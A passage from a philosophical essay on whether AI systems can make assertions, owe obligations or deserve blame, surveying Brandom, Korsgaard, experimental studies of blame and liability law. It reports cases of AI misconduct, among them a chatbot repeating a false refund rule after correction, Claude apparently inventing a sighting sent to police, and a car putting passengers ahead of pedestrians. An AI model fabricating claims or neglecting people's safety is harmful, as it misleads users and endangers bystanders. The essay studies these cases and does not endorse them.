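Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents a system interacts with can sanction it. The ratings that shape a model in training usually come from other people, so Mina's complaint would not normally affect the model she was talking to. An agent with a memory could store her correction and consult it before answering her again. A marketplace could also publish customers' ratings of each agent and send less work to those with low scores. Mina's response would then affect the agent that had misled her, and that agent would clearly meet the second condition if it adjusted what it said to protect its rating.

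It is harder to say whether the agent would meet the third condition. Suppose it plans ahead to keep its rating high because a low one would prevent it from winning work. Losing credibility would then frustrate one of its goals. If persistently pursuing a goal is enough for caring, the agent has something to lose even if it isn't conscious. If caring requires that things feel good or bad, memory and ratings are not enough to make the agent care. The same doubt applies to the claim that retraining penalises a model.

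Companies make the first answer a little more plausible. A company isn't conscious, but it can make false statements in a press release, and losing its customers' trust is bad for it. One could reply that its owners and staff are the ones really harmed. That reply would exclude an agent with no owner, but it also implies that a speaker's interests may derive from those of others, so an agent owned by a small business might have interests in the same way. The conclusion about LaMDA and Sparrow therefore doesn't automatically apply to current agents, though memory and a reputation are not enough to reverse it.

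### Speaking for the shop

If the chatbot asserted nothing, perhaps the shop asserted the false rule through it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. Philip Nickel, who first applied the idea to machines, compared a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible for the request.

Williams and Bayne explain that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two senses of speaking as a proxy. Someone who reads out another person's script is a conduit, and only the person behind the script asserts anything. A spokeswoman who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. A shop's chatbot also composes its own sentences, but on Butlin and Viebahn's view it can't be the second kind of proxy, because nobody can sanction it.

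The shop can still use the chatbot to make assertions, provided the shop takes responsibility for whatever the chatbot writes. In that case, the shop has told Mina something false twice, and she should complain to the shop. This fits the Canadian tribunal's decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had also misled a customer about refunds.

Proxy assertion works less well when no human endorses what the AI says. No one at Anthropic endorsed the sighting that Claude invented, so no human told the Philadelphia police about it through Claude. If Claude can't make assertions either, then nobody testified, even though the message the police received had the form of testimony.

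### Keeping score

In Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), to assert something is to undertake a commitment, which makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim and accepting what follows from it. A speaker is entitled to a claim if she can justify it, and others may then rely on it as a premise. Everyone in a conversation keeps track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

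If Mina treats the chatbot as a player, she can keep its score. When it says that customers have ninety days to return a purchase, she records that it is committed to that rule, and therefore to the claim that she can return her sixty-day-old boots. At first she assumes it is entitled to the claim about the rule, since shops usually know their own rules. When she shows it the real rule, which sets a thirty-day limit, it has to defend its claim or withdraw it. It withdraws the claim and is now committed to the thirty-day limit. When it repeats the ninety-day rule, it is committed to two claims that can't both be true, and Mina stops treating what it says about refunds as a reason to believe anything.

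A speaker who makes claims without being entitled to them may face sanctions. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) mentions criticism, exclusion from later discussions and, for serious professional errors, formal punishment. Brandom imagined a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. They might beat a man who enters without one or bar him from the weekly festival. One can describe the beating simply as an event, but barring him changes what he is *permitted* to do, so describing it requires mentioning another norm.

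Losing the authority to speak about refunds, like being barred from the festival, changes the speaker's standing in the game and need not hurt the speaker. A chatbot with no interests could therefore lose its entitlements, so Butlin and Viebahn's third condition may not be needed for every response that matters in a conversation. Such a loss would count as a sanction in the stricter sense only if it was also unwelcome.

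Explaining norms by sanctions of this second kind doesn't remove the sanction theory's regress, because each sanction already presupposes a norm. Brandom accepts this. He avoids the regress by not trying to reduce norms to facts about who hurts whom, but he therefore never explains norms in non-normative terms.

Something can produce the right words without taking part in a conversation. Brandom gives the example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. It works only as a measuring instrument, because it doesn't understand what its squawk implies or rules out. He also describes a two-year-old who walks in and announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't really mean it, because she doesn't see what the statement would require her to do.

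Sparrow and Flenady argue that AI systems are like the parrot. They wrote that ChatGPT could report that a red thing isn't green, but couldn't stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. The point about stopping is outdated, since AI systems drive cars that stop at red lights, and a shop's AI agent could issue the refund it had just described.

Their remaining claim is about responsibility. They argue that machines can't assert anything, because asserting is an act one must answer for and machines can't be morally responsible for anything. They think machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that make talk of remorse and punishment meaningful, but they say their argument works for any reader who already agrees that machines aren't responsible. It therefore can't persuade a reader who doubts that. In their view, the chatbot's words give Mina a reason to believe the refund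 rule only if a person vouches for them, and that person must then answer for them when the rule turns out to be false.

### Norms on the human side

Brandom thinks that a speaker's standing depends on other people recognising it, which suggests that an AI system might gain standing if people recognised it as a speaker. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's account to argue that no improvement in the system could give it that standing. In Fenoglio's view, all the normative activity in a conversation between a person and a language model is the person's. People decide whether an output is correct, they alone are accountable for it, and it has no standing until somebody takes it up.

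Mina can therefore judge the ninety-day rule false, but the chatbot hasn't made a mistake, because it never made a commitment that could fail. It also didn't go back on anything when it repeated the rule. Mina expected truth from text that was produced without any guarantee of it. The shop that deployed the chatbot is answerable, and it should add checks or supervision.

Fenoglio holds that this would be true of any model, however capable. A participant in the practice must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlements. No test of a system's abilities would show that it is in this position, just as no test of a woman's legal knowledge would show that she is a judge. People are more likely to forget this as systems become more fluent.

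The comparison with judges also shows how the situation could change, since a legal system can appoint the woman as a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the required position. For example, a consumer authority might license individual AI agents to state shops' refund rules, hear complaints about the agents, and withdraw the licence of any agent that kept misleading people. If that were enough, the asymmetry would depend on present institutions, and people could end it by changing them. Capability would still matter, since licensing Brandom's parrot would not make it a speaker.

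Fenoglio also infers too quickly that the system isn't accountable because humans are. When a human assistant misstates the refund rule, the shop may have to honour what the assistant said, but the assistant has still made a mistake and can owe Mina a correction. The shop's responsibility doesn't rule out the assistant's, so Fenoglio needs another reason to conclude that the chatbot has none. Fenoglio's reason is that the chatbot has no position in the practice, but Fenoglio and Löhr disagree about whether people are already giving it one.

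### Nobody else to blame

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that we can't help attributing responsibility for utterances to chatbots. We can only describe what they do with words like "state", "promise" and "apologise", and these words imply commitments. If a friend promises to mow your lawn, she owes it to you in particular, and you in particular may complain if she doesn't. It is hard to say what a promise would be without such a relationship.

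Löhr accepts that the proxy account works for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes you the apology. Mina's chatbot seems similar, because the refund rule is the shop's and only the shop can pay her. Löhr could therefore agree that she should complain to the shop.

But Löhr also imagines a future "Alexa 2.0" that spends a year learning its owner's habits and needs. Suppose this assistant, rather than the shop's chatbot, tells Mina that she has ninety days, promises to remember her correction, and then repeats the error. The shop never told her any of this. Amazon can say that it sold her a learning system, that learning systems make mistakes, and that no engineer chose or could have predicted what the assistant said. Mina has a complaint about a false statement and a broken promise, and on Löhr's view the assistant is the best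 target for it. We must then either say that the assistant never spoke, which would leave us without words for what it did, or, as Löhr prefers, broaden our notion of responsibility to include it.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers another way to make sense of such talk by treating conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. People say that a character in a novel broke his promise without supposing that anyone owes anything, and Mina could say in the same spirit that the assistant promised. Williams and Bayne object that this treats a chatbot as no closer to being a speaker than a pocket calculator is, which seems wrong. But even if make-believe is a poor description of chatbots, it shows that people can talk this way without believing in the obligations.

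The assistant's apology illustrates the difference. People apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the form of an apology because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt that they are the kind of agent that can apologise. Mina may be unable to hear the words as anything but an apology, but that doesn't show that the assistant has apologised.

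Löhr partly concedes this by proposing to broaden the notion of responsibility, which would be unnecessary if it already covered chatbots. We could call the assistant responsible whenever it says something false and no human is at fault. Whether it would then owe Mina the truth depends on what the broader notion still implies. If the notion no longer implies that the assistant could recognise her complaint as legitimate, it may be useful for tracking errors, but the assistant would not have the kind of obligation that Darwall describes.

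The repeated error also counts against Löhr's conclusion. When a human assistant repeats a mistake after being corrected, Mina has more reason to blame him, because he was careless about something he knew. Löhr says that if Alexa keeps making mistakes for months, when it should have learned better, Amazon becomes liable for a defective product. So as the error persists, Mina's complaint shifts from Alexa to Amazon.

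## What blaming AI systems achieves

When researchers ask people about harm that an AI system has caused, many blame the system as well as the company behind it. Some philosophers think that blaming the system is useful even if it never had an obligation. A few think that blame could help turn it into an agent that has obligations.

### Who blames AI systems

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes experiments based on real cases from Florida in which a program had estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. In one experiment, with 200 participants, either an AI program or a human adviser advised a judge on whether to grant bail. In another, with 194 participants, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, half of them involving AI, and rated several kinds of responsibility, including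 blame.

Participants blamed the AI programs about as much as the humans, but were less willing to say that the programs ought to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes. If blame presupposes an obligation, one would expect them to have blamed the programs less. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because participants were less willing to assign blame and liability than any other kind of responsibility, whether to humans or programs. Lima and colleagues suggest that participants blamed both alike because they thought both had contributed equally to the outcome.

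*Blaming Humans and Machines*, a later paper by the same researchers (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), also asked about developers and users. Its three studies, with 209, 406 and 538 participants, described a job applicant or patient called Taylor. A company's program rejects Taylor for a job, or a hospital's program classifies Taylor as a non-urgent case, after which Taylor either gets some medication or dies waiting for a doctor. Participants blamed the developer more when the program gave Taylor's sex or race as its reason, and they blamed the hospital more when Taylor died. The discriminatory reason made almost no difference to how much they blamed the program, and Taylor's death made only a small one.

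The best predictor of how much people blamed the program was whether they thought anyone could sensibly blame a machine. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who stressed the program's role or said it was to blame gave it about 1.8 points more blame than those who didn't, and those who said that machines can't be blamed gave it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the program, against 3% without them. But participants wrote the explanations to justify their ratings, and someone who had already blamed the program would naturally say that it was to blame, so the figures don't show whether the belief or the rating came first.

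In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

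Participants thought the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, a person or a company. Whether Jarvis knew mattered most, for both blame and wrongness. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, knowledge scored 0.22 for blame and the type of agent only 0.04. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the person or the company. They also blamed it less than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and suspect that people look for a human to hold responsible once someone has been harmed. The evidence for this difference in blame is weak, since it was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

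All these experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot, and participants judged systems they had only read about. A newer experiment suggests that many people still blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. The researchers had first taught them to look for lack of care, causation and foreseeable harm. Even so, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system, which cannot bear fault under American law.

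### Blame as evidence of fault

None of this shows that resentment of AI systems is fitting, any more than a village's resentment of a supposed witch shows that she killed its cattle. Stuart and Kneer concede that their results don't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. But they argue that blame is fundamentally a social phenomenon, and that if enough people blame machines, the practice will gain moral and legal significance. It probably will, as any widespread practice does, but that wouldn't make the blame fitting.

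One could instead treat popular blame as evidence, since many people's judgments are better evidence than one person's. The farm experiment offers some support for this, because participants cared about what Jarvis knew, as a careful judge would. But they learned what Jarvis knew from the story, so they never had to work out whether a robot can know that it is poisoning people. Whether their blame is fitting depends on facts of that sort.

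People's reactions to machines also depend on things unrelated to fault. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) collect examples from research on gendered robots. In one experiment, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. In another, adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more. Stedtler and Leventi worry that such habits will carry over to how people treat women. The examples mostly measure liking rather than blame. Still, if a robot's gender can change whether people like it for refusing a command, the number of hostile reactions to a machine is poor evidence that it has done wrong.

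### What people use blame for

Another defence of blaming AI systems doesn't require them to be at fault. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame does for people and whether it can still do enough of this when aimed at a machine. They consider only systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on both. Their main example is a driverless car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety.

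They set aside retribution because they don't think it is good for the guilty to suffer and doubt that blame could harm an AI system anyway. The other uses of blame require different things of the car.

| Use of blame | What it does | Must the AI system understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | Makes a repetition less likely | No, but the system or its engineers must register the blame and adjust |
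| Conversation with the system | Draws out an explanation, an apology or a change of mind | Yes |
| Conversation about the system | Helps people work out what they find acceptable | No |
| Protest | Puts on record that nobody should treat people this way | No |
| Signalling | Shows others which norms the blamer supports | No |
| Managing relationships | Adjusts trust and reliance | No, but the system must be able to meet the relationship's standards |

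Blame could change the car's behaviour in two ways. A human supervisor might review the complaints and reprogram the car, or the car might learn from them directly. The car itself responds to blame only in the second case. Altehenger and Menges think machines might learn from blame better than people do, since a well-programmed machine won't lose its temper and blame somebody else. That depends on people blaming machines in ways that teach them to behave well. Stuart and Kneer point out that if people blame robots less when more harm results, a robot that learns from blame could end up choosing the more dangerous option.

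Blaming somebody can also start a conversation in which they explain themselves or ask for forgiveness. When Altehenger and Menges wrote, they thought AI systems couldn't take part, because the systems couldn't explain or justify how they had reached a decision. Current models readily produce explanations and apologies, although a plausible explanation may not be the true one. But blame can start a useful conversation even if the machine doesn't take part. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can neither answer nor reform, and those discussions help the living to recognise similar wrongs. Pedestrians can likewise discuss among themselves what the car did.

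People can protest against a target that doesn't understand the protest. They protest against dictators who will never hear of it, to stand up for themselves and for others the dictator has mistreated. A closely related use of blame is signalling. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who angrily objects shows the other customers whose side she is on. Altehenger and Menges expect this to matter more as machines take over jobs in which people can treat one another badly.

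The idea that blame helps manage relationships comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is to recognize that they have damaged a relationship and to revise one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine an employer whose butler draws up careless staff plans, so the employer gives the task to someone else. If the employer had an AI system that began to neglect the plans to hunt for bargains, he could respond similarly by no longer relying on it and ordering another.

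This is the least convincing of the uses. A detective who stops relying on a faulty thermometer isn't blaming it. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the thermometer makes no decisions, whereas the system chose bargains over staff plans. But the employer can respond to the system just as the detective responds to the thermometer. If the system's decision makes that response count as blame, then this kind of blame is little more than ceasing to rely on something that makes decisions, and a person could do that without thinking the system had owed him anything.

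Protest and signalling are more plausibly forms of blame, but they can just as easily be directed at an innocent target. A crowd that wrongly believes a woman is a thief can still show how much it values honesty by denouncing her. Altehenger and Menges accept this. They claim only that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh, and they treat whether any AI system deserves blame as a separate question. They make the same distinction about children, who aren't fully blameworthy but whom it can be right to blame because doing so has good results.

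### Blame that runs ahead of its target

Blaming children may help them become people who deserve blame when they do wrong, a purpose that denouncing a dead slaveholder lacks. The English philosopher Bernard Williams described a related effect on adults in his 1989 essay "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame". He thought a person has a reason to do something only if he could arrive at it by sound reasoning from things he already cares about. This creates a puzzle when people blame a man who treats his wife badly and truly doesn't care. They say he ought to have treated her better, which suggests he had a reason to, but on Williams's theory he may have had none.

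Williams thought blame could still have a point if the man wanted the respect of people he himself respected. When they blame him, they treat him as if his wife's feelings already gave him a reason to behave better. Her feelings don't yet give him one, but his wish for respect does. If he behaves better and reflects on why they minded, he may come to care about her feelings for her own sake, and those feelings will then give him a reason. This kind of blame, called proleptic blame, can't change a man who cares about nobody's respect. Williams thought that people give up blaming such a man and regard him as hopeless or dangerous.

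Victoria McGeer has extended the idea from hard cases to everybody. In McGeer's view, even adults need support from other people's expectations and complaints to maintain their ability to respond to moral reasons. McGeer calls this support scaffolding. An adult whom nobody challenged would gradually get worse at noticing what he owed to others. So a responsible agent must be sensitive to being held responsible, and blame both presupposes the ability to respond to moral reasons and helps to sustain it.

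Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), also justifies blame by its effect on people's moral abilities, but he assesses the practice as a whole. He thinks it is justified if it tends to make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. A particular act of blame need not improve anyone, so it can be right to blame a dying man. Vargas also thinks only those who already have the relevant abilities are responsible. His theory could therefore recommend a practice of blame that trains AI systems well, while implying that they do not deserve blame for mistakes they make before they have those abilities.

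Williams would ask whether Claude wants anyone's respect. McGeer would ask whether complaints help keep it responsive to moral reasons, and Vargas would ask whether it already has the abilities that responsibility requires. None of them holds that expressing blame is enough to create an obligation.

### A child and a model

A father scolds his two-year-old daughter for biting her brother, and she bites less afterwards. A developer gives a low score to a model's answer that includes an invented witness, and the model then makes things up less often. Both corrections worked without the girl or the model first having to understand what was wrong. The comparison is natural, but it is weaker in the respects that matter to proleptic blame.

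When a father scolds a girl for making her brother cry, the scolding works through her own limited understanding. She hears that her father is cross, minds that he is, and connects this with her brother's tears. Training adjusts a model after a low score whether or not the model can represent anyone's disapproval. Williams's mechanism requires the kind of influence scolding has, since the bad husband in his example improves because he cares what his friends think.

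Training on human ratings might still give a model something like a concern for approval. But the wish for respect that Williams had in mind is selective, so the husband can ignore a friend who thinks wives deserve no consideration. A model that learned only to get high scores from any rater would learn as readily from praise for a convincing lie as from praise for honesty.

Another problem is identifying who develops in response to blame. The girl who bit her brother is the same person who later understands why she shouldn't have, whereas the instance of Claude that wrote to the Philadelphia police has presumably had no later life in which to understand anything. The model could be said to develop instead, because further training starts from the numbers that earlier training produced. But then a detective's resentment would reach the model only if Anthropic decided to pass it on.

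Correcting an AI agent in conversation is closer to scolding. A user can tell the agent that the police might have arrested an innocent man because of what it wrote, and the agent can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, or for longer if it has a memory. The agent responds to the content of the complaint, including why the act was wrong. This is nearer to the feedback McGeer describes, but its effects would have to last. The father would hardly be bringing the girl up if she needed the same scolding every morning and behaved no better at night.

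It is hard to tell when such correction has succeeded. Continued good behaviour is not enough, because a habit can outlast the rewards and punishments that produced it. The girl gives better evidence if she also stops pinching, which nobody has scolded her for, and fetches a cold cloth when her brother bumps his head. Researchers can look for similar signs in a model by testing it on cases unlike those in its training.

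Parents have good reason to hope that a toddler who bites will grow up to see why they shouldn't, because most do. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so treating a model as if it will come to see moral reasons is riskier, and people may be harmed if they begin to trust empty apologies.

Even if a model did acquire the ability, blame might not have been necessary. Developers could try having it study explanations of how false evidence hurts people, without expressing disapproval of anything it had done. If that worked, the model would have the same obligations as one that had learned from angry users, because on Darwall's account obligations depend on having the ability and not on how it was acquired. McGeer could reply that the ability needs constant upkeep from other people's reactions. That may be true of humans, whose attention drifts towards their own convenience, but the claim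 would need separate evidence for a model whose weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, would reject the comparison with a child. They argue that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are engineered. Parents shape their children too, so the argument works only if engineering differs from upbringing in a relevant way. The most likely difference is control, because a developer can rewrite a model's aims in a way that no parent can rewrite a child's. But control comes in degrees, and developers often fail to get the behaviour they ask for. If control is the reason for exempting robots from moral responsibility, the exemption should weaken as developers' control over them weakens.

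### Responsibility without understanding

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, accepts that blame works mainly by conditioning, and infers that it can directly teach people to behave well but can't directly teach them to do so for the right reasons. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend resents him, and wanting to avoid more resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong.

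People are also bad at detecting one another's reasons. They praise a helpful colleague without finding out whether he was trying to impress someone, and they rarely question people who follow the rules. Gogoshin argues that everyday practices of praise and blame therefore require only reliable good behaviour. If being responsible means meeting that standard, then a robot that could reliably follow the moral rules of its surroundings would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community. It wouldn't need to be conscious or understand why the rules matter. Gogoshin compares its programming with the conditioning people undergo.

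The argument's weak step is inferring what people are looking for from what they can observe. An examiner sees only a student's answers, but the exam is meant to test understanding, and a student who has memorised a stolen answer sheet hasn't shown any. Similarly, people judge motives by behaviour because they have little other evidence. When they learn that a colleague was helpful only in order to steal a client, they withdraw their praise, although what he did for them hasn't changed. Gogoshin agrees that people value good motives but thinks that blame and praise can't track them well enough. That is a reason to blame cautiously, but motives are still the standard for blame and praise.

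Gogoshin's standard also seems to exempt adults who persistently break moral rules, because it defines responsibility as the ability to follow those rules reliably. Gogoshin accepts this, so the view exempts a lifelong swindler, whom most people would consider a clear case for blame, but counts a robot as responsible if it follows the rules reliably, even if it has never understood a complaint. Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's foot but answers to nobody would also pass Gogoshin's test, as would a machine incapable of answering to anybody.

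Gogoshin admits that robots can't meet every demand that people make of wrongdoers, since they can't feel guilt and nobody can really forgive them. Blaming one could leave what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum". As a remedy, Gogoshin proposes institutions that would compensate victims and make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who can't. These would also serve people whose upbringing, illness or addiction has left them unable to answer fully for what they do. This is a sensible way to treat victims whether or not the robots are responsible agents.

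Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, includes some AI systems using David Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, which Tollon used to exempt them from all three kinds of responsibility. According to Gogoshin's summary, Tigard thinks a system with one of the relevant features could be responsible in that respect while lacking the others. For instance, a system might be answerable for its judgments without having the regard for others that accountability requires. Tigard also points to systems that could learn from people's negative reactions, and observes that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to show the response we hope for from a person.

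Tigard acknowledges that this proposal describes general ways of holding very different things responsible, which differ from the fuller responsibility that people ascribe to one another. Tigard also says that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. Wallace's objection, which Tigard mentions, is that theories explaining blame by its effects may not distinguish wrongdoers from anyone else whom it would be useful to treat the same way. Mill's account has this problem because it ties wrongness to useful punishment. The part of Tigard's case that relies on learning has it too, since feedback can also correct a fault that involves no wrongdoing.

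### Letting the makers off

Blaming a machine may also do harm by drawing attention away from the people who built or deployed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that, as people lose direct control over complex computer systems, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what the systems do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, which developers and deployers can already use as an excuse. A company that wants to widen the gap has good reason to encourage talk of a rogue AI.

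Altehenger and Menges take seriously the worry that blaming AI systems could let a guilty company off, and they make three replies. First, they claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which the worry may outweigh. Second, in some cases nobody else is to blame. Third, blaming the machine is sometimes worth that risk. If the robot waiter humiliates a customer and its designer is on another continent, objecting to the robot may be the only way another diner can show solidarity at that moment.

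The diner example gives the argument less support than it requires. The diner could say loudly that nobody should treat customers like this, or that the restaurant should be ashamed, and the customer would get the message. The other two replies are sound but leave the practical question open, because people who are angry at a machine rarely know yet whether a human was at fault. They can find out through an investigation, provided their anger at the machine hasn't already satisfied them.

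Experiments give some idea of how often people blame a machine instead of its makers. In their 2023 studies, Lima and colleagues found that participants who explained their judgments by stressing the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more than others did. In one of the three studies, however, participants whose explanations left out the developer and user blamed both slightly less.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports how participants judged stories about a user and an AI system, some of which also included a developer. Adding the developer hardly changed participants' judgments of the AI system, but it led them to rate the user as less causally responsible. They held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI system had played a leading part. They judged a developer who ignored safety evaluations for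 profit much like one who had never carried them out.

This is mildly reassuring, but participants in the experiments read a short description of everyone's part and then answered questions about each party. Nothing similar prompted readers of the TechRadar headline about Claude's "rogue behavior" to think about Anthropic. The results also don't show what happens when a company spends money to persuade the public that its product acted alone.

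People who are told not to blame an AI system don't necessarily shift that blame back to the company. Nguyen and colleagues collected verdicts from mock jurors, then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide up the fault again without it. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI system, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

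Shifting even a little blame from a machine to a victim can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose a woman loses $100,000 in a scam, and a juror who at first assigned her no fault moves five percentage points of fault from the machine to her. Comparative negligence reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, so she can recover $95,000. Contributory negligence bars a victim who is even slightly at fault from recovering anything, so she gets nothing. The mock jurors seldom moved their verdicts across such a threshold when they learned about it.

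Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect everything she is owed from any one of those at fault. A company could then no longer avoid most of the damages because jurors had shifted the machine's share of the blame to a user who cannot pay. But if jurors shifted some of that share to the victim, she would still be owed less, unless the court also stopped them from blaming her in the machine's place.

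## The view that obligations rest on the agent's own commitments

Many philosophers think that outside pressure, such as threats, penalties and resentment, can get an agent to do what it ought to do but can't explain why it ought to do it. A jury's verdict, for example, can settle who pays for a scam, but it can't make it true that an AI system was obliged to prevent the scam. Followers of Immanuel Kant look for the source of obligation in principles that the agent itself endorses. Moral realists think that moral reasons apply to any agent able to respond to them, whatever it endorses.

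### The compulsory logic course

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, begins with a sympathetic account of why sanctions once seemed necessary. A philosophy department can require its students to take logic, partly because it can refuse them a degree, though the model student takes the course simply because it is required. The department could give a student from elsewhere equally good reasons to study logic, but it couldn't require her to. Hobbes and Pufendorf thought similarly that reason shows which conduct is a good idea, and that a ruler with the power to punish makes it a requirement.

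But if the department's authority is only its power to withhold degrees, the theory fails, like Austin's, when there is no chance of a penalty. On such a theory, Korsgaard writes, "a crime I get away with is no crime at all".

She thinks the same problem applies to any attempt to base obligation on a natural force, including one inside the agent. If sympathy obliged people to help one another, those who felt none would have no obligation to help. Developers who replace an AI agent's aversion to penalties with an aversion to lying therefore haven't found the source of a duty to be honest. If the aversion were the source, an agent with a weaker one would owe people less honesty.

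### Binding oneself

Korsgaard's own answer starts from reflection. Unlike other animals, a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether that is a reason to act. To answer, she needs a principle she accepts, and such principles express her practical identities, Korsgaard's term for the descriptions under which she values herself. A woman who values being a psychiatrist, for example, is obligated to keep her patients' secrets because that identity rules out revealing them. If she reveals one, she punishes herself with guilt and remorse. On this view, Hobbes and Pufendorf were right that obligation comes from a lawgiver, but the lawgiver is each person's own mind.

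The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso who values being a man of honour would then be obliged to carry out murders. Korsgaard has an argument that everyone who reflects is also bound by something more general:

1. A reflective agent can act only on what it takes to be a reason.
2. What it takes to be a reason depends on some identity that it values.
3. It needs such an identity because it is a reflective agent, whatever else it is.
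4. So it can't consistently value any identity without valuing its own nature as a reflective agent.

She makes this argument about human beings and calls what they must value their humanity. But its steps depend on reflection, not biology, so it would also apply to an AI agent that really asked whether its impulses were reasons.

The argument doesn't yet show that anyone owes anything to others, since I could value my own humanity and leave you to value yours. To close the gap, Korsgaard imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor obliged to stop. You would think so just because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too. The argument relies on the resentment that the wrongdoer imagines feeling. The stranger's anger only draws attention to a demand that the wrongdoer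 already makes of everyone else.

Korsgaard's theory is weakest in her claim that you could escape the argument only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise. Darwall's naïve practical reasoner could understand the plea and still treat it only as information about what the stranger wants.

### Reasons that nobody has to enact

Realists think obligations don't need the further grounding that Korsgaard is looking for. Inventing a sighting could get an innocent passer-by arrested, and on their view that is a reason against doing it for any agent that can take it into account, even if nobody punishes the agent, trains it to care or asks for its endorsement. In the early twentieth century, H. A. Prichard argued that it makes no sense to ask why one should do one's duty. The answer "because it is your duty" is circular, and "because it will make you happy" gives the wrong kind of reason.

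Korsgaard replies that the realist leaves a fair question unanswered. Someone who learns that morality requires her to die rather than do a certain thing may want to know whether the claim on her is justified, and the realist can only say that it is. The realist can answer that Korsgaard's alternative also risks giving the wrong kind of reason. If I shouldn't invent a sighting because I couldn't live with myself afterwards, the reason is about me, when it ought to be about the man who would be arrested. Korsgaard sees this danger and needs the argument about the stranger to avoid it. If that argument fails, the realist has the better account of whom the duty is owed to.

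Realists still have to say which agents moral reasons apply to. Semler (2025) gives an answer that suits them in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, where she distinguishes two levels of moral agency. A deontic moral agent, which can act and has moral concepts, can do wrong. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him follows the rule about sharing, but would stop if selfishness brought him more playtime. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame, because it understands and responds to moral reasons. In January 2025, Semler thought that AI systems could in principle reach both levels, but that existing ones had reached neither.

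On this account, an AI system might do wrong even though nobody could fittingly blame it. Semler supports this with the case of Kanav, who is coerced into stealing a co-worker's dog. The theft was wrong even though Kanav wasn't responsible for it, so perhaps some agents can only do wrongs they aren't responsible for. Darwall could accept what Semler says about Kanav but reject the inference. People can normally hold Kanav to account, and coercion is his excuse here, so the case doesn't show that an agent could have obligations if nobody could ever hold it to them.

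### Dispositions and commitments

A rule that merely describes an agent's habits doesn't bind it, whether obligations depend on the agent's commitments or only on its ability to respond to reasons. Akeel Bilgrami, a philosopher at Columbia University, has explained what commitment involves beyond habit. Philosophers treat beliefs and desires both as dispositions to behave in certain ways and as states that involve norms. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021), a summary of the book in which Bilgrami developed his view, identifies this ambiguity and separates the two ideas.

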